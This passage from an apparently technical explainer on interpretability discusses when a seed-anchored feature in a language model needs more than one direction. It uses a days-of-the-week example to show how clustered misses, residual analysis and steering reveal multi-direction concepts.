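For text, the equivalent of a mask would be a label on every token that expresses the concept, which is far more work than a seed list. A seed-word version would also need a new limit, because even if u is one of a block's 12 directions, the other 11 can point anywhere and the block may have little to do with the concept. The limit could instead apply to each contribution z_gD_g. In the example with the hours, every contribution has a seed share of 0.5, so one block with three directions passes a limit of 0.4 and reproduces the whole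 circle. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

### Signs that one direction is not enough

The simplest sign is that the misses cluster by subtype. Suppose a feature for days of the week is active in 600 of 700 passages, with 100 passages for each day. If it misses about 14 passages for every day, a lower threshold or more data may help. If it misses only the 100 Sunday passages, its recall is the same 86%, but the feature does not cover the concept. A seed list without "Sunday" could cause the same pattern, so the list is the first thing to check. If the feature still misses the Sunday passages after refitting with the word added, and no free feature has absorbed them, the concept probably needs more directions.

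The analyst can also subtract the anchored feature's contribution from the activations for passages with the concept and check whether the remainder still predicts the subtype. In the simplified weekday example, the remainders differ along six directions of equal importance, which suggests separate features for the days. If the days were points on a circle, the remainders would differ along only two such directions, which would suggest a block. Real remainders also contain everything else in the passages, so the analyst should look for directions that also separate the subtypes in held-out text.

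Steering gives a third sign. If a feature makes the model write about days but can't make it choose a particular day, the feature represents only what the days share. Such a feature is enough to detect or promote the general subject, but changing Wednesday into Thursday requires the difference between two features or a movement within a block.
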